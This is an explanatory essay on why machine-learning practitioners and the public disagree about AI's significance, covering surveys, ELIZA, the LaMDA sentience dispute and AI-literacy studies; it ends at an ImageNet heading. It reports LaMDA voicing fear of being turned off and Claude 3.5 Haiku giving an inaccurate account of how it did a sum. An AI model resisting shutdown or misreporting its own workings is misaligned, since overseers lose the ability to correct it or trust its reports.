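# Why machine-learning practitioners and the public disagree about the significance of AI advances

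## What people disagree about when they call an AI advance significant

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. Practitioners, who build, train or study these systems professionally, often judge a new system differently from the public, meaning adults who don't work in the field. Which group considers an advance more significant has varied.

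In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose. It astonished many people, but most researchers were unimpressed. When Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called it "nothing revolutionary", others in the field generally agreed, according to Carpenter (2023), in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative.'* By October 2026 practitioners expected more of AI than the public did. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 39% of US adults surveyed, and 91% of surveyed staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and published the study, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

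Part of this reversal comes from a change of question. The researchers of early 2023 were discussing how OpenAI had made a product that already existed, while the 2026 survey asked what future systems will be able to do. One person could hold both views, believing that familiar methods, developed far enough, might still lead to a Nobel-level discovery. The groups also differ, since the staff of one company are not the research community at large. But the 2026 gap is 52 percentage points on a single question, so differences between the years cannot account for it.

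### Three senses of "significant"

An advance can matter in at least three ways. Technical novelty is how much a system's methods differ from what researchers already knew. Capability is what the system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Social impact is how much the technology changes what people and institutions do. LeCun was talking about novelty. Many people who marvelled at ChatGPT were reacting to its capability, or to the effects they expected it to have on schools and offices.

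The three do not always occur together, because several stages separate a method from its effects. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay on how AI spreads through an economy, describes four: invention (new methods), innovation (products that people can use), adoption (the decision of a person or firm to use a technology) and diffusion (the wider social process by which use grows). Novelty belongs to the invention stage, while social impact comes only with adoption and diffusion, which can take decades. A clever method may never reach those later stages, and a product can reach them in weeks even if it contains no new method.

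Disagreement about an advance's significance may have little to do with the facts, as a case from November 2026 shows. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved it with the help of Claude. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and the Lean community verified it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, called this "perhaps the most momentous event in the history of modern mathematics". De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, were unmoved, arguing that a proof should give people insight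 and that this one gives none.

Yates could agree with De Toffoli and Duede that the code passes the checker and has so far taught mathematicians very little, and they could still disagree about its significance. Yates is judging capability, and he thinks AI has overtaken humans at arguably the hardest kind of thinking. De Toffoli and Duede are judging social impact within one profession, because they ask what the result does for people who work in mathematics. They also refuse to call the result a proof, but that is a disagreement about what the word should mean, which running the checker again would not settle.

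### Big and good are different beliefs

Approval is separate from all three senses of significance. A person may think AI will change everything and dread it, or think it a pleasant toy. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 US adults in which overall sentiment about AI was 42 out of 100, more negative than positive. The respondents expected AI to make the economy grow, but they did not expect it to bring jobs.

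Axios' *The three realities of AI* sorts people into power users, who run AI systems around the clock; doubters, who still see AI as glitchy chatbots; and resisters, who think they know where AI is heading and want no part of it. Resisters are closer to power users than to doubters on how significant AI is, even though a resister and a doubter might sign the same petition against a data center.

Practitioners can combine the two beliefs in the same way. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, describe the head of alignment science at Anthropic, whose field is getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. He clearly considers AI important, and he put the odds that it will kill humanity within a decade at over 10%.

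In surveys that ask both how large AI's effect will be and whether it will be good, the group that expects a larger effect is not always the one more likely to expect a good one. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040 and whether its effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be good (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, expected a slightly smaller effect than the AI experts did, yet more of them expected a good one (69.8% against 57.5%). Much of the older literature measures only approval. When Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, summarize earlier comparisons as a trend of practitioner optimism and public pessimism, they are describing how welcome AI is to each group, not how large an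 effect each group expects.

### Who counts as a practitioner

Loakman and Lin's 2025 survey also shows how loose the category is. They recruited through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media and a site where people trade survey answers, and they let respondents classify themselves. Sixty-nine people said they were academics in the field and 33 said they worked in the industry. The researchers then dropped anyone in those two groups who rated their own knowledge of AI, general or technical, below 3 out of 5, which left 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public. They set the threshold low to keep people who work with AI every day without a deep understanding of how it functions. This choice is defensible, but it means that some of their practitioners could not explain how the systems they use were developed. An earlier comparison by the Pew Research Center, an American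 polling organisation, used a different criterion and surveyed more than 1,000 people living in the United States who had published on AI.

"Expert" is an even broader term. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the founding paper of the panel (LEAP) that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month, counts computer scientists, economists and technologists as experts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts took part in the second round: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. More than half came from economics or policy. Many of them have probably never trained a model, though many probably know a great deal about AI.

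People who work with AI have different daily experiences of it. Academic researchers build their careers on new methods, so they have good reason to ask first whether a method is new. Staff at AI laboratories see from the inside how one model replaces another. Some programmers may delegate work to AI all day but know little about how models are trained, though journalists often group them with the people who build AI. A finding about one of these groups may not hold for the others.

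### How a language model is made

Most of the systems in dispute since 2022 are language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers build them in stages, which help explain why practitioners and the public can view the same product differently.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers gather an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the open web, and split it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. They feed the text to a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then changes the numbers slightly so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. After trillions of these changes, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. To do so it has had to learn grammar, a great many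 facts and some ability to reason, but it is still a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

Training on human feedback turns this text-continuing model into one that answers requests. People write example answers, or read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second network to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the second network. This training improves the model's politeness and usefulness more than its knowledge.

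In the third stage, training with checkable rewards, a program judges the model's answers instead of a person. The problems have answers that can be verified automatically, such as a sum with a known result or a piece of code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and the training program strengthens whatever led to the ones that passed. This works best where an automatic check exists, so it tends to produce uneven capability. A model may be superb at programming and mediocre at a task that looks no harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to carry over to "anything you can definitely test".

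The public sees only the finished product. A developer can make that product far more useful by improving the second stage alone, and a practitioner will then see a modest technical step while a user sees a machine that has suddenly learned to talk. Checkable rewards can have the opposite effect, since a person who mostly asks for help with emails may hardly notice that a model has become much better at mathematics.

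### Surprise

People often call an advance significant when what they mean is that they did not see it coming. Surprise, unlike significance, has a standard mathematical measure. If a person had given a result the probability p before it happened, then the surprise it carries for that person, in units called bits, is

surprise = −log₂(p)

A result that someone had given an even chance carries 1 bit, because −log₂(0.5) = 1. Each halving of the probability adds another bit, so a result at 25% carries 2 bits and one at 1% carries about 6.6. A result that someone thought certain carries none. (Pretraining uses the same quantity. What the nudges drive down is the network's average surprise at the next token.)

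In the second round of the expert panel, in August and September 2025, the experts put a 10% chance on AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven famous problems in 2000. In September 2026, as De Toffoli and Duede recount, OpenAI released a proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. For someone who still held the experts' 10%, the news carried about 3.3 bits of information. The same news carried 1 bit for an enthusiast who had said 50% and 6.6 bits for a sceptic who had said 1%.

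Surprise therefore depends on the observer's forecast, not on the size of the advance. The winning numbers in a lottery that draws six balls from 49 carry almost 24 bits of surprise for anyone who knows the odds, but they affect almost nobody. An advance that everyone expected carries almost no surprise, yet it can transform an industry. Someone who says "I expected this" is describing their forecast and may still think the advance is enormous.

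Forecasts also change, sometimes too slowly. The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium Prize Problem, like Navier–Stokes, and its proof came about two months after the one for Navier–Stokes. Yet by Yudkowsky's account, forecasters a week beforehand still expected it in 2035. In practice, most people never write a probability down, so when asked afterwards how surprised they are, they have to reconstruct what they used to believe. Someone who has since read ten articles on the subject may sincerely remember having known all along.

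### The candidate explanations

Practitioners were less impressed than the public in 2022 but more impressed in 2026, so an explanation that works in only one direction can account for only one of those years. Several of the explanations below may apply at once.

- Knowing the mechanism may take the wonder out of a system's output, or may let a person see what the same mechanism could do next.
- Training in statistics may help someone to recognise a large advance in a table of error rates that looks dull to everyone else, and may also lead them to overlook what the table leaves out.
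- People start from different baselines, so that a model which is a small step beyond last month's research system is a leap beyond the last chatbot that a casual user tried.
- Practitioners may have access to stronger models: VandeHei and Allen note that the big laboratories work with new ones weeks before release, while Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla whom Axios quotes, says many people let one session with ChatGPT's free version define their view.
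- Self-interest and selection may colour practitioners' judgement, since many of them earn well from AI (a potential conflict of interest that Loakman and Lin raise over the use of copyrighted training data) and people who expect much of a technology are likelier to go and work on it.
- Some people take social adoption as the measure of importance, and will wait for changes in how others live and work before they call any system significant, however well it performs.

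## ELIZA in 1966 and LaMDA in 2022: what knowing the mechanism does to wonder

Practitioners may see less in a chatbot than the public does because they know how it works. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, proposed this idea in the 1966 paper that introduced ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, which imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversations. ELIZA is a good test of the idea because its mechanism is simple enough to describe almost completely.

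### How ELIZA produced a reply

A user typed a sentence on a typewriter linked to a large computer, and ELIZA typed one back. Its phrases came from a script, a separate list of keywords with rules attached. Weizenbaum (1966) described one script at length in *ELIZA*. It imitated a Rogerian therapist, who mostly turns a patient's remarks into questions. He chose this setting because patients accept a therapist who seems to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

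Weizenbaum worked through what happens when a user types "You are very helpful":

1. ELIZA scans the sentence from left to right and finds the keyword "you". The script swaps "you" for "I", so the sentence becomes "I are very helpful".
2. ELIZA tries the keyword's decomposition rules, which are templates for cutting up a sentence. In these templates a 0 stands for any number of words, including none. The template (0 I REMIND YOU OF 0) doesn't fit. The next one, (0 I ARE 0), does, and it cuts the sentence into four parts: nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful".
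3. ELIZA takes the first reassembly rule attached to that template, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM 4), and puts the fourth part in place of the number. It types "What makes you think I am very helpful".

The next time a sentence fits the same template, ELIZA gives the next reply on the list, "Does it please you to believe I am", followed by whatever the user wrote. Both replies appear in that order in the sample conversation Weizenbaum printed.

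Keywords also have ranks. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranks "I", so ELIZA can ask who in particular the user is thinking of. If a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA may type "Please go on".

The cleverest moment in the sample conversation comes at the end, when the user types only "Bullies". ELIZA replies with what looks like a therapist's insight, asking whether that has anything to do with the fact that "your boyfriend made you come here", which the user had mentioned near the start. ELIZA had built and stored this question when it found the word "my" in the earlier remark, and it printed the question because "Bullies" contained no keyword. The largest dictionary anyone had tried by then held about 50 keywords.

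### "I could have written that"

Weizenbaum reported that some people who talked to ELIZA were "very hard to convince" that it was not human. *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a set of University of St Andrews lecture notes on his later book, lists three reactions that shocked him: people wanted private conversations with the program, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some people believed that ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. In the book, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the computer scientist behind the world's first chatbot dedicated his life* quotes him as writing that he had not realised that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking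 in quite normal people".

Weizenbaum wrote the 1966 paper partly to make ELIZA less impressive to readers by explaining how it worked. Programs can dazzle even the most experienced observer, he wrote, but once someone explains the inner workings in plain language, the "magic crumbles away". The observer then thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios.

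Weizenbaum's claim is about understanding a particular program, not about expertise in general. By his account, an experienced programmer who hasn't seen the program's rules is as open to wonder as anyone else. Knowing that ELIZA was a program, as his secretary did, is much less than knowing how it chose its replies.

The evidence for the claim is thin. Weizenbaum didn't say how many people he had watched, and he didn't compare users who knew the rules with users who didn't. He sketched experiments of this kind, including one in which the subjects know from the start that they are talking to a machine. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum built ELIZA for such research and never intended it as a chatbot. But Weizenbaum never ran the experiments, and decades passed before other researchers measured how knowledge of AI relates to enthusiasm for it.

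### The AI effect

Weizenbaum's observer shows what people now call the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine does it. Writers have given at least three accounts of the effect.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, suggested that behaviour looks intelligent to an observer who cannot follow how it comes about. Once the observer can follow it, he feels a little fooled and calls it "merely mechanical". Weizenbaum reported this suggestion in a 1962 article that Shrager reprints in part.

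In his *CV*, the computer scientist Larry Tesler dates his version to about 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". People usually misquote it as a remark about artificial intelligence. Tesler's reason was that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so whatever a machine or an animal can do has to be something else. That reason has nothing to do with understanding the machine.

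In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes, leaving AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. This happened with software that reads printed text and with speech recognition.

If Minsky is right, learning how a program works makes people less impressed by it, so practitioners should be less impressed than the public. Tesler's account implies no such gap, because a person can defend the idea that humans are unique without knowing anything about computers. McCorduck describes which field gets the credit. Of the three accounts, only Minsky's supports the view that practitioners are less impressed because they know more.

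The AI effect is sometimes reasonable. People had good reason to treat reading as a sign of general intelligence when every reader they had met was a person. When a machine could read print but do nothing else, they could reasonably conclude that reading took less intelligence than they had thought. Discounting achievements this way becomes unreasonable when someone decides in advance to do it for every task, because then no achievement could count.

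### An engineer who believed the machine

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job was to check the company's chatbot LaMDA for prejudice, said publicly that it was sentient, or able to feel. LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, was a neural network trained on text that included a lot of dialogue. In the conversations published in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), he asked about its inner life, and its replies described joy, loneliness and a deep fear of being turned off.

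Google had already looked into the matter. A spokesperson said the company had told Lemoine there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it", according to Fortune's *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (2022). It also said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and nobody else had reached his conclusion. Google put him on leave for breaking confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July, as Khushi (2022) reported for Reuters.

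Nearly every prominent researcher outside Google who commented took the company's side (Kahn, 2022, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the claim "nonsense on stilts". Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, compared Lemoine to a dog that hears a voice from a gramophone and thinks its master is inside.

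Lemoine's technical job did not settle his view. He knew LaMDA's general design and told it during the interview that it was a neural network with billions of weights (numbers adjusted during training). But he admitted in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot* (2022) that he had never had access to the parts of the system that might show what was happening when it claimed to meditate. His reasons were largely religious. Lemoine, who describes himself as a Christian mystic priest, asked who he was to tell God where souls could be put. Friendly Letter's *Has an AI program gone sentient and what does that mean* quotes a post in which he argued that science has no accepted definition of sentience, so everyone involved, including him, was relying on personal, spiritual or religious beliefs. Knowing more about the mechanism would therefore probably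 not have changed his mind.

Experts who knew how the systems worked didn't completely agree either. In February 2022 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI and one of the people who knew most about building large language models, wrote that the models of the day might be "slightly conscious".

The transcript is weak evidence of sentience, whatever one thinks about consciousness. Lemoine began by telling LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and a model trained to continue a dialogue will plausibly tend to produce replies that fit such an opening. When asked what gave it joy, LaMDA produced an answer about spending time with friends and family, which the people who wrote its training text had but it did not.

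Some critics went further than the evidence allowed. David Pfau, a researcher at Google's sister company DeepMind, predicted that people would one day be incredulous that anyone had thought language models were intelligent. That prediction looks wrong now, given Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis four years later. Intelligence is separate from sentience, since a mouse presumably feels pain but cannot do algebra. Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, said during the same dispute that people were too prone to confuse the two. A researcher in 2022 could have dismissed the idea that LaMDA had feelings and still expected a great deal from its successors.

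### When knowing the mechanism is enough

Someone who says "I know how it works, so it is not impressive" is assuming that what they know explains the behaviour that impressed everyone else. For ELIZA this is true, because anyone with the script and a pencil can work out its replies, silly ones included. "You are a frying pan" can get "What makes you think I am a frying pan", because the rule works the same way whatever the words mean. Readers can check this against the original program, since Lane, Hay and colleagues found a printout of the code in Weizenbaum's archives and got it running again (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025).

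LaMDA's builders knew the arithmetic that the network performs and the training procedure that set its weights. But unlike ELIZA's rules, those weights were not written by a person, and nobody could work out the network's behaviour by reading billions of numbers. Similarly, a breeder who has selected horses for speed for thirty years knows how he got a fast horse but may have no idea what changed in its muscles. When LaMDA generated the claim that its code contained variables for its emotions, Lemoine replied that some of the weights might correspond to feelings, but "we don't know how to find them". This was a better answer than many of his critics gave.

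Weizenbaum had anticipated this situation in a joke. Mocking his colleagues, he remarked in the 1962 article that programs so complex that their own author loses track, including learning programs, "obviously have the highest IQ's". The joke is still a fair warning that people's failure to understand a network does not show that it is doing anything clever, because an unreadable mass of numbers could also be doing something stupid.

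### "It only predicts the next word"

Sceptics can answer that they don't need to read the weights, because the training goal already shows what the weights are for. Popular Science's *Unpacking Google's 'sentient' AI controversy* quotes Marcus comparing language models to foreign-language Scrabble players who use English words to score points without knowing what they mean. Pretraining rewards plausible continuations of human text. Since people write constantly about their reasons, memories and fears, a successful model will produce such talk whether or not it has any of its own. ELIZA's users showed how readily people attribute understanding to a program that has none. On this view, neither fluency nor the user's sense of being understood is evidence that a chatbot understands.

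The argument that a language model only predicts the next word is very hard to answer when it is about feelings, but much weaker when it is about capability, because "predicting the next word" describes a task without specifying how the model does it. A network that has to predict what follows "36 + 59 =", and millions of other sums, could memorise answers or learn to add, and we can only find out which it did by examining its internal workings.

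Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes from its internal activity. In March 2025, a group of them at Anthropic described what happened inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". The researchers found that before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented possible last words, including "rabbit". When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". The model still produced one token at a time, but it had selected a last word in advance and wrote the line to lead up to it.

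In another experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an intermediate step that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with the activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. These results are stronger evidence than a good conversation, because the researchers altered an internal step and the output changed as their explanation predicted. But their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

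The same research weakens Lemoine's kind of evidence, a model's descriptions of itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. That description matched what people write about addition rather than what the network had done, and LaMDA's account of its own emotion variables deserves no more trust.

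Shrager also thought that language models, like ELIZA, could appear to understand for a short while but got lost once a conversation changed direction or referred back to something earlier. That comparison no longer holds, because ELIZA discarded almost everything the user typed, while a language model can draw on the earlier conversation for each new token. The slogan is also out of date as a description of training, because the stage that uses checkable rewards favours correct answers over likely text.

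Weizenbaum proposed a more useful standard in his follow-up paper, *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967). He argued that absolute understanding is impossible for people and machines alike, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. By that standard, a practitioner's knowledge can justify either more or less skepticism about a model. Practitioners have good reason to discount a model's moving speech about loneliness because they know it learned from human writing, but they also have good reason to expect more of it than a casual user would, because they know developers can train it on any task whose results can be checked automatically.

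## Seven studies of AI knowledge and enthusiasm

Most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. For *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), the marketing researchers Tully, Longoni and Appel surveyed 63 X users, 30 LinkedIn users, 38 business students and 301 people on the survey site Prolific. In each group, between 64% and 74% made this prediction. They also asked 36 senior executives at a large European insurer which customers they would target with new AI products, and all 36 chose customers who knew more about AI.

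In seven studies, Tully and colleagues mostly found that people who knew less about AI were more enthusiastic about it. This fits Weizenbaum's claim that explaining a program destroys its magic. He had only anecdotes to support the claim, while the seven studies used test scores from nearly 5,000 people.

### What the tests asked

The researchers define AI literacy as objective knowledge about AI, which they measure with a test rather than by asking people how much they think they know. Receptivity is a person's inclination to use AI. For some studies, the researchers wrote a test of 25 multiple-choice questions, which data scientists and programmers vetted. In one question, people choose the name of the step in which a trained model makes a prediction from new data (inference). For the other studies, they had Claude and ChatGPT write a test of 17 questions, one for each item on a published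 list of AI skills. In one of these, people choose which of four things does not run on AI: self-driving cars, chatbots, Google's search or a basic calculator.

A practitioner might dispute parts of the answer key. The 17-question test counts it as correct that people program AI systems "by computer code" and as wrong that they do so "using data", even though that is how machine learning works. On a question about where AI typically excels, pattern recognition counts as correct but creativity does not. People could get this question wrong because they think highly of AI, which would help produce the link between low scores and enthusiasm that the researchers were looking for. But the link remained when the researchers counted only the questions on technical understanding, which exclude the one about creativity.

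### How strong the link is

Each slope below is the change in receptivity per additional correct answer. The last column gives the share of the variation in receptivity that literacy accounts for, calculated as t² / (t² + df) from the t statistic reported with each slope and its degrees of freedom (df, slightly less than the sample size).

| Study | Participants | Literacy measure | Receptivity measure | Slope | Share |
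|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Index of AI talent | % agreeing with four statements about AI | −8.80 (per log unit) | 36% |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | 25 questions | Use of a chatbot for assignments, 1–5 | −0.05 | 5% |
| 3 | 401 online workers | 17 questions | Past use of five kinds of AI tool, 1–5 | −0.09 | 8% |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | 25 questions | Preference for AI over a human, 5 tasks, 1–7 | −0.10 | 10% |
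| 5 | 1,000 Prolific users | 17 questions | The four statements from Study 1, 1–7 | −0.04 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | 25 questions | Preference for AI over a human, 26 tasks, 1–7 | −0.05 | 4% |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | 17 questions | Preference for AI over a human, 10 tasks, 1–7 | −0.12 or +0.08, depending on the tasks | – |

The comparison of countries is probably the least informative, although it looks the most impressive. It compares an index of each country's AI talent, built from job titles, coursework and programming activity, with an Ipsos poll of 19,504 adults from late 2021. In a country with twice the talent score, agreement with the poll's four statements was about 6 percentage points lower, or under 4 points lower once the researchers adjusted for human development. However, the talent index mostly describes a country's specialists, while the poll describes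 its online population. One of the statements, that AI products would "profoundly change my daily life" within three to five years, comes close to a judgment of significance, and people in talent-rich countries agreed less with that one too.

Among individuals, the link is real but small. In Study 2, the students saw a sample of a chatbot's writing and said how they would use the chatbot for four assignments, including a poem about falling in love in Venice and a report on the start of the First World War. The scale ran from not using the chatbot at all to handing in its text unchanged. Students with ten more correct answers scored, on average, half a point lower on this scale.

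A general dislike of technology can't explain this. In Study 3, high scorers were more ready than others to adopt new technology, yet they reported using AI less. The slope hardly changed when the researchers controlled for technology readiness, general knowledge, desire for autonomy and gender.

### The case for magic

Tully and colleagues think that people who don't know how AI works find it magical, feel awe, and therefore want to use it. In Study 4, participants rated statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and in Study 5 they also said whether thinking about AI gave them goosebumps. People who scored higher on the test of AI knowledge reported finding AI less magical and feeling less awe.

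The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between test scores and receptivity runs through these feelings. In Study 4, they estimated how much the sense of magic falls with each extra correct answer, and how much receptivity rises with the sense of magic among people with the same test score. Multiplying the two slopes gives the part of the link that runs through magic. This part was between −0.01 and −0.03, out of a total slope of −0.10, so magic accounts for perhaps a third of the link at most. In Study 5, the part running through magic and then awe was between −0.02 and −0.05, which could be the whole link, though the total slope was only −0.04.

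The multiplication can't show which feeling came first. The numbers would look the same if people called AI magical because they already enjoyed using it. A supplementary experiment with 1,032 US adults came closer to a direct test. Some participants read a description of AI-made music as "enchanting and magical", others read that it was "practical and efficient", and everyone said how likely they were to use AI to write a birthday song for a friend. If awe drives the link, it should be stronger after the magical description. The correlation was −0.12 after the magical description and −0.06 after the practical one, as predicted, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.38). The experiment gives the theory very little support, but it doesn't refute it, because a few adjectives may be too weak to change how anyone feels about AI.

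### Tasks that reverse the relation

Study 7 offers better evidence. The researchers had Claude write ten pairs of tasks, with both tasks in a pair taken from the same line of work. In each pair, one task seems to need distinctly human traits, such as emotion or a sense of humour, and the other needs traits that people also ascribe to machines, such as logic. For example, one pair contrasts painting an abstract picture of inner emotions with copying a portrait from a reference image, and another contrasts end-of-life care with analysing medical test results. A separate group of 102 people agreed that the tasks in each pair differed in this way. Each participant in the main study then rated either all ten human-seeming tasks or all ten others.

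People with higher scores were again less willing to hand the decision to AI for the human-seeming tasks, but they were more willing for the other tasks. Among people with three more correct answers than average, willingness was about a third of a point lower for the first set and a quarter of a point higher for the second. According to the magic theory, people feel no awe when a computer works out how much fabric a clothing factory needs, so their choice depends on how well they think AI will do the job.

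Careless responses could also explain why higher scorers distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of task. Someone who clicks through a survey without reading will both fail the literacy test and rate all tasks much alike. Participants had to pass two attention checks before they started, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Public feeling about which tasks need a human has probably also changed. All seven studies predate the agents of 2026, which can do long tasks on their own. Tully and colleagues allowed for such changes, writing that the link they found might hold only until AI's capability matters more to people than the appeal of magic.

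### Awe and judged capability

Study 5 is the most relevant to the dispute between practitioners and the public because the researchers asked the same 1,000 people how much awe they felt and how capable they thought AI was. The capability questions covered seven tasks, including composing a song, writing a news article and piloting a plane. For each extra correct answer on the test of AI knowledge, participants' awe was 0.14 points lower on a seven-point scale, their fear of AI's effect on humanity was 0.09 lower, and their rating of its capability was 0.07 higher.

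Awe is a feeling that something exceeds one's understanding, while judged capability is a belief about what that thing can do. A stage magician may feel no wonder at a colleague's act and still judge the colleague's skill better than anyone else in the hall. Similarly, a practitioner can be less awed by a chatbot than the public is and still expect more from it, so a researcher's lack of awe doesn't imply a low forecast.

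The evidence that better-informed people rate AI as more capable, however, comes only from Study 5. In a follow-up to Study 6, 203 people rated AI's ability at 26 tasks, and their literacy scores made no detectable difference (p = 0.53). Neither sample is strong evidence about practitioners. The median participant in Study 5 got 13 of 17 questions right, and a person could get all 17 right without ever training a model.

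Willingness to use AI is also a poor measure of how significant people think it is. A student may refuse to let a chatbot write her love poem because she wants to write it herself, and still believe that chatbots will put half the country's publishers out of business. The fear results in Study 5 are consistent with this, since people with lower scores were both keener to use AI and more worried about its effect on humanity.

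### Replications and contrary findings

Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the public data from Study 3. He reproduced the overall link, then split it by type of tool. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, literacy had no clear link to use after he adjusted for age, income and other traits, though a weak link reappeared with the original study's controls. For image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps, the link was strong. Scoring one standard deviation higher on literacy (just over two questions) went with about one-third lower odds of having tried such a tool. He concludes that people with lower scores had tried more kinds of AI product, but that this doesn't show they were more receptive to AI in general.

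Careless answers could also contribute here. Between 65% and 78% of participants said they had never used each of those less common tools, so anyone ticking boxes at random would appear to have tried unusually many of them. Inouzhe Valdes himself warns that errors in self-reported use could distort the result if they are correlated with low literacy.

*Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy* (Das, Thompson and Bego, 2026) supports the original finding. Among 212 first-year students tested in autumn 2025, those with more experience of generative AI scored slightly lower than those with less (55% against 60%). The difference is about half a question on an 11-question test, and the questions did not work well together as a measure of one thing.

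Tully told the Wall Street Journal that the people who know most about wine love it, but "With AI, it's the opposite", as relayed in Futurism's *Mirror World*. In a larger survey, *AI advocates and cautious critics*, Bewersdorff et al. (2025) tested 1,465 university students in Germany, Britain and the United States in December 2023 and found no correlation between AI literacy and use (0.00). Students who knew more had slightly more positive attitudes to AI (0.13) and slightly fewer negative ones (−0.13). This agrees with the lower fear in Study 5, but not with the idea that knowledge makes people less keen on AI.

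The pattern across countries also differs in these data. Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues (2025) found in *A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students* that German students had the highest test scores, had the most positive attitudes and used AI most often in their studies. Data from three rich countries can't overturn a pattern across 27, but they show that it need not hold among countries at a similar level of development.

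Knowledge and use can also rise together. In *Survey Highlights Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence*, Schumann reports that in a late-2024 US survey of nearly 4,800 people, those with higher incomes and more education used AI more, trusted it more and knew more about it. In April 2026, YouGov found that 41% of daily AI users knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model", compared with 34% of the population. Age may explain much of that gap, since 60% of Generation Z knew this and only 18% of baby boomers did.

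Some of the conflict comes from how researchers measure knowledge. Finney, Mehou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative AI Literacy of Incoming American College Students* that the most common kind of AI literacy scale asks people to rate themselves, which mixes what they think they know with their attitudes and habits. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge 12 statements about AI, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample 48%.

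Researchers relying on self-ratings would have concluded from the same people that heavy users know far more. Loakman and Lin screened practitioners by self-rated knowledge, so they may have selected partly for confidence.

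## The 2012 ImageNet result: what training in statistics shows and hides

Machine-learning practitioners constantly judge systems from tables of error rates, a skill that quizzes about AI don't test. The 2012 ImageNet result, which changed computer vision, consisted of little more than two numbers in such a table. People with this skill could see at once that the result was unusual.

### The contest

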